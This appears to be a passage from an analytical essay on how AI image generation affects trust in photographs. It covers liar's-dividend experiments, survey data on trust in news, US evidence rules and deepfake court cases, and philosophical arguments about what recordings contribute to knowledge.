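The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a liar gains by calling a genuine recording fake. Public warnings about fakes may increase this benefit by making such denials easier to believe. The tactic predates current AI editors. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen "fake photos" when asked about pictures of police violence in Catalonia.

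Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the first experiments on whether this works, with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a real report of a former politician saying something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in another the politician blamed political opponents. In four of the five experiments, the comparison group saw no response from the politician.

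When participants had read about the scandal, both versions raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest effect. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

When participants had watched a video, the false claim had no detectable effect in three of four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, the version of the claim that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers could not tell whether this was because more people had heard of deepfakes by then, an election had just taken place, or the sample was different.

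Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that video was less secure than these results implied. In early 2024 they showed a German sample of 182 people a genuine clip of one of two little-known American politicians slurring a speech, followed by a written statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologized. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology.

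This comparison cannot show that lying is better than silence. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so it may have lowered the ratings without the lie raising them. The lie did make people more likely to think that the clip was manipulated, but in Grohmann and colleagues' statistical model, that belief accounts for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. People may also have preferred a politician who fought back. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno similarly found that such claims raised support without consistently reducing belief that the scandal was real. A politician can therefore benefit from the liar's dividend even among people who still believe the recording.

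It is more worrying for evidence that participants in the German experiment remained unsure about a genuine clip even after they saw the politician in it apologize for the speech, apparently admitting that the clip was real. They gave it an average rating of 4.1 on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), where 4 meant undecided.

Neither team tested still photographs. False denials could work better against photographs than against videos, because photographs lack the voice and movement that may make a video hard to deny, but this is a guess. A liar needs only the public to know that fakes exist, so preference training could make a denial more plausible but isn't necessary for it to succeed.

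### Has trust in news pictures fallen?

Surveys usually measure trust in news in general, so they offer little direct evidence about trust in photographs. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2025 found that 40% of people across 48 markets trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years. This stability suggests that AI images are not destroying trust in news as a whole. Trust in photographs could still have fallen, since someone can trust a newspaper's reporting while doubting its pictures.

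In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of American adults said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people, while 53% had little or no confidence that they could. The 53% figure measures people's confidence in their own judgment at one time, so it cannot show that they trust news photographs less than before.

The experiments on the liar's dividend also tested whether false denials damage trust in the media. In Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's studies, a false claim of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, though trust was lower than after an apology. Grohmann and colleagues found no direct effect even compared with an apology. Participants who thought the clip was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but they may have distrusted it already. A single false denial seems to have little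 effect on general trust, but hearing hundreds of them over several years could have a different effect.

### Photographs in court

A lawyer introducing a photograph in a US federal court must, under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the picture is what the lawyer says it is. Normally a witness vouches for the picture, though the witness need not have taken it. The "silent witness" theory covers pictures of events that nobody saw.

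The judge can admit the photograph without being convinced that it is genuine, as long as a jury could reasonably think so. The jury then hears both sides and decides how far to believe it. If a garage attendant testified that the photograph of the mayor matched what happened, that would usually be enough to admit it. The other side could then question the attendant, demand the original file or call a forensic expert.

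False memories could weaken this procedure. The attendant checks the photograph against memory, but may already have seen an altered copy online. If the copy put an envelope in the mayor's hand, the attendant might sincerely remember an envelope. The testimony would then match the photograph because the photograph had shaped it, but the jury would treat them as two separate pieces of evidence. Lawyers can reduce the risk by recording a witness's account before showing the witness any pictures.

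The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has considered two changes, one of which is a draft addition to Rule 901 on alleged AI fakes. A party who called a picture fabricated would first have to offer enough evidence to support that finding. The party relying on the picture would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the present one. A lawyer could not discredit a genuine photograph merely by mentioning AI, and a well-founded challenge would make a fake harder to admit. In 2025 the committee chose to keep this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

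The other proposal, Rule 707, would apply the courts' existing reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. The rule could affect the use of a detector's result on a photograph, but it is not aimed at forged pictures presented as real. The judiciary accepted comments on it from August 2025 to February 2026. On the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027, so judges still decide these disputes under the existing rules.

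In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case, the plaintiffs submitted a video that they said showed a witness giving a statement. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the speaker's flat voice and unnatural, repeated expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake, and threw out the case in September 2025. The existing rules were enough to deal with the fake, but the judge detected it through flaws that better software would remove.

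In *Huang v. Tesla*, the family of a man who died in a crash wanted to question Elon Musk about his recorded statements on the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were authentic and argued that Musk, as a famous person, was a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they really said. In a tentative ruling, she ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the statements.

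Unlike a reader, a court can order people to testify, demand original files and punish lies. Photographs may therefore remain useful in court after people stop trusting them on social media. These powers help less when someone cannot afford a forensic expert, or when the only person who could vouch for a photograph is afraid to come forward.

### Rini, Fallis and Habgood-Coote

Three philosophers who have written about deepfakes disagree about what photographs and other recordings contribute to knowledge, and so about what society could lose.

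Rini argues that recordings keep testimony honest. They help settle disputes when people give conflicting accounts, and they give anyone who might have been recorded a reason to speak truthfully and carefully. Suppose investigators ask the mayor's driver what happened in the garage. If there may have been a camera, the driver risks exposure by lying. That risk falls once people can plausibly dismiss recordings as fake. If Rini is right, ordinary testimony will then become less reliable, even about events that nobody photographed.

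The best reply is that recordings can deter lies even if people don't believe all of them. A liar has to worry about any recording that might be verified, and usually cannot know which ones exist. If the driver thinks there is a 60% chance that a camera recorded the scene and a 90% chance that people would believe the recording, the driver's estimated risk of exposure is 54%. If fakes cut the chance of belief to 50%, that risk falls to 30%, which may still be enough to deter a lie. The reply works well for a ceremony full of press photographers, but poorly in a country where the government controls most of the cameras and can dismiss other recordings as fake.

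Fallis argues that recordings carry less information as false pictures become more common. Even a perfectly rational viewer who never believes a fake must then settle for weaker conclusions.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga's doubts about the size of this loss depended partly on the cost of faking, which has since fallen. A stronger reply today is that the amount of information a picture carries depends on which pictures a viewer can tell apart, for example by their source. Suppose the mayor's photograph is equally likely to come from a careful agency, where the chance of a false picture is 0.001, or from a stranger, where it is 0.05. A viewer who does not know the source should be about 69% confident that the handover happened, but knowing the source would change this to 98% for the agency's picture and 53% for the stranger's. Reliable information about sources can therefore restore much of the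 loss, even if no fakes are removed. Fallis could answer that such information can also be forged, and that SalamPix's customers did believe they knew where their pictures came from.

Habgood-Coote thinks that trust in photographs rests on the practices around them, so he doubts that the technology deserves so much credit for that trust or blame for its loss. People faked photographs from the early days, yet photography still became a trusted source. On this view, predictions of an "epistemic apocalypse" wrongly treat that trust as a product of cameras rather than a social achievement. If photographs are losing credibility, the remedy is to repair those practices. Kouchari's case supports this view, because the best evidence that his pictures were genuine was a second photographer's record of the same scene.

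This case also supports the strongest reply to Habgood-Coote. The normal practice worked, with two named photographers and a wire service, but many people still believed an anonymous account with colored maps. Good practices can establish that a photograph is genuine without persuading people who don't take part in them. These practices also depend on the pixels more than Habgood-Coote suggests. An agency can enforce a ban on altering photographs because the camera leaves an original to compare with the published version. If cameras began to redraw scenes, editors would have much less to check.

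Photographs from outside news organizations can still be valuable when people examine them closely enough. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist at BBC Verify, told CJR that his team had identified 326 people in photographs from a Tehran forensic center after the crackdown on protesters in January 2026. Eyewitness accounts, other reports and videos from across the country led the team to believe that the real death toll was much higher. A single photograph from that center, posted by an unknown account, would have been much easier to dismiss.
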